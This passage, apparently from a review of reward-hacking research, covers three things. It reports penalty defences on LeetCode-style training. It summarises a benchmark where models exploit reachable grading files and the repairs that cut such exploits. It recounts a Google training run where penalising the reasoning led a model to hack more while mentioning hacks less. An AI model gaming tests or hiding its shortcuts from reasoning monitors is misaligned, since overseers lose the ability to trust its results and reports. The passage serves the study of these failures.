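| Loophole, additive | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Loophole, multiplicative | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No loophole, no defence | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
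| No loophole, multiplicative | 2.7 | 15.0 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

The last two rows show that the defence by itself barely lowers accuracy. This suggests that the remaining cheating causes most of the accuracy loss that persists when the loophole is open, which is 3.2 points for Phi-4-mini. The defence's small effect is unexpected, because with α = 2 the formula removes the whole reward from any correct answer with an above-average shortcut score, whether or not it cheats. Presumably enough correct answers have below-average shortcut scores for the policy to keep learning.

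The multiplicative version also worked on Qwen3-4B, the model that Wong and colleagues used. It reduced cheating from 79.0% to 18.1% of problems and raised accuracy from 11.5% to 20.1%. However, a model that still cheats that often is hardly safe to rely on, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler.

### Repairing the environment

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how much such restrictions help. It gives 13 models multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or making a program faster, with files and software tools. In the ordinary version, the models can reach some of the grading files, as in many public benchmarks. The repaired version protects the grading files, hides information that could give away answers, checks each step and randomises intermediate results.

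The repairs cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a reduction of 87.7%. The models completed 83.2% of tasks before the repairs and 82.8% after, a difference well within chance. Stricter protection of the grading process reduced exploits by 41.5% on its own, and limiting file access reduced them by 36.9%.

Repairs avoid the side effects of penalties because they do not change the reward for honest work. But Thaman tested finished models and did not train any in the repaired environment. The remaining 0.8% could matter much more in training, where a rare exploit can spread. In the LeetCode experiment, Qwen3-4B rose from 0.09% to 79%. The 0.8% also includes only exploits that the benchmark's rules recognise.

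Exploit rates also rose on harder versions of the tasks, which took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts. The rate went from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by accident, to this reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

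According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks grew in proportion to those signs, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.
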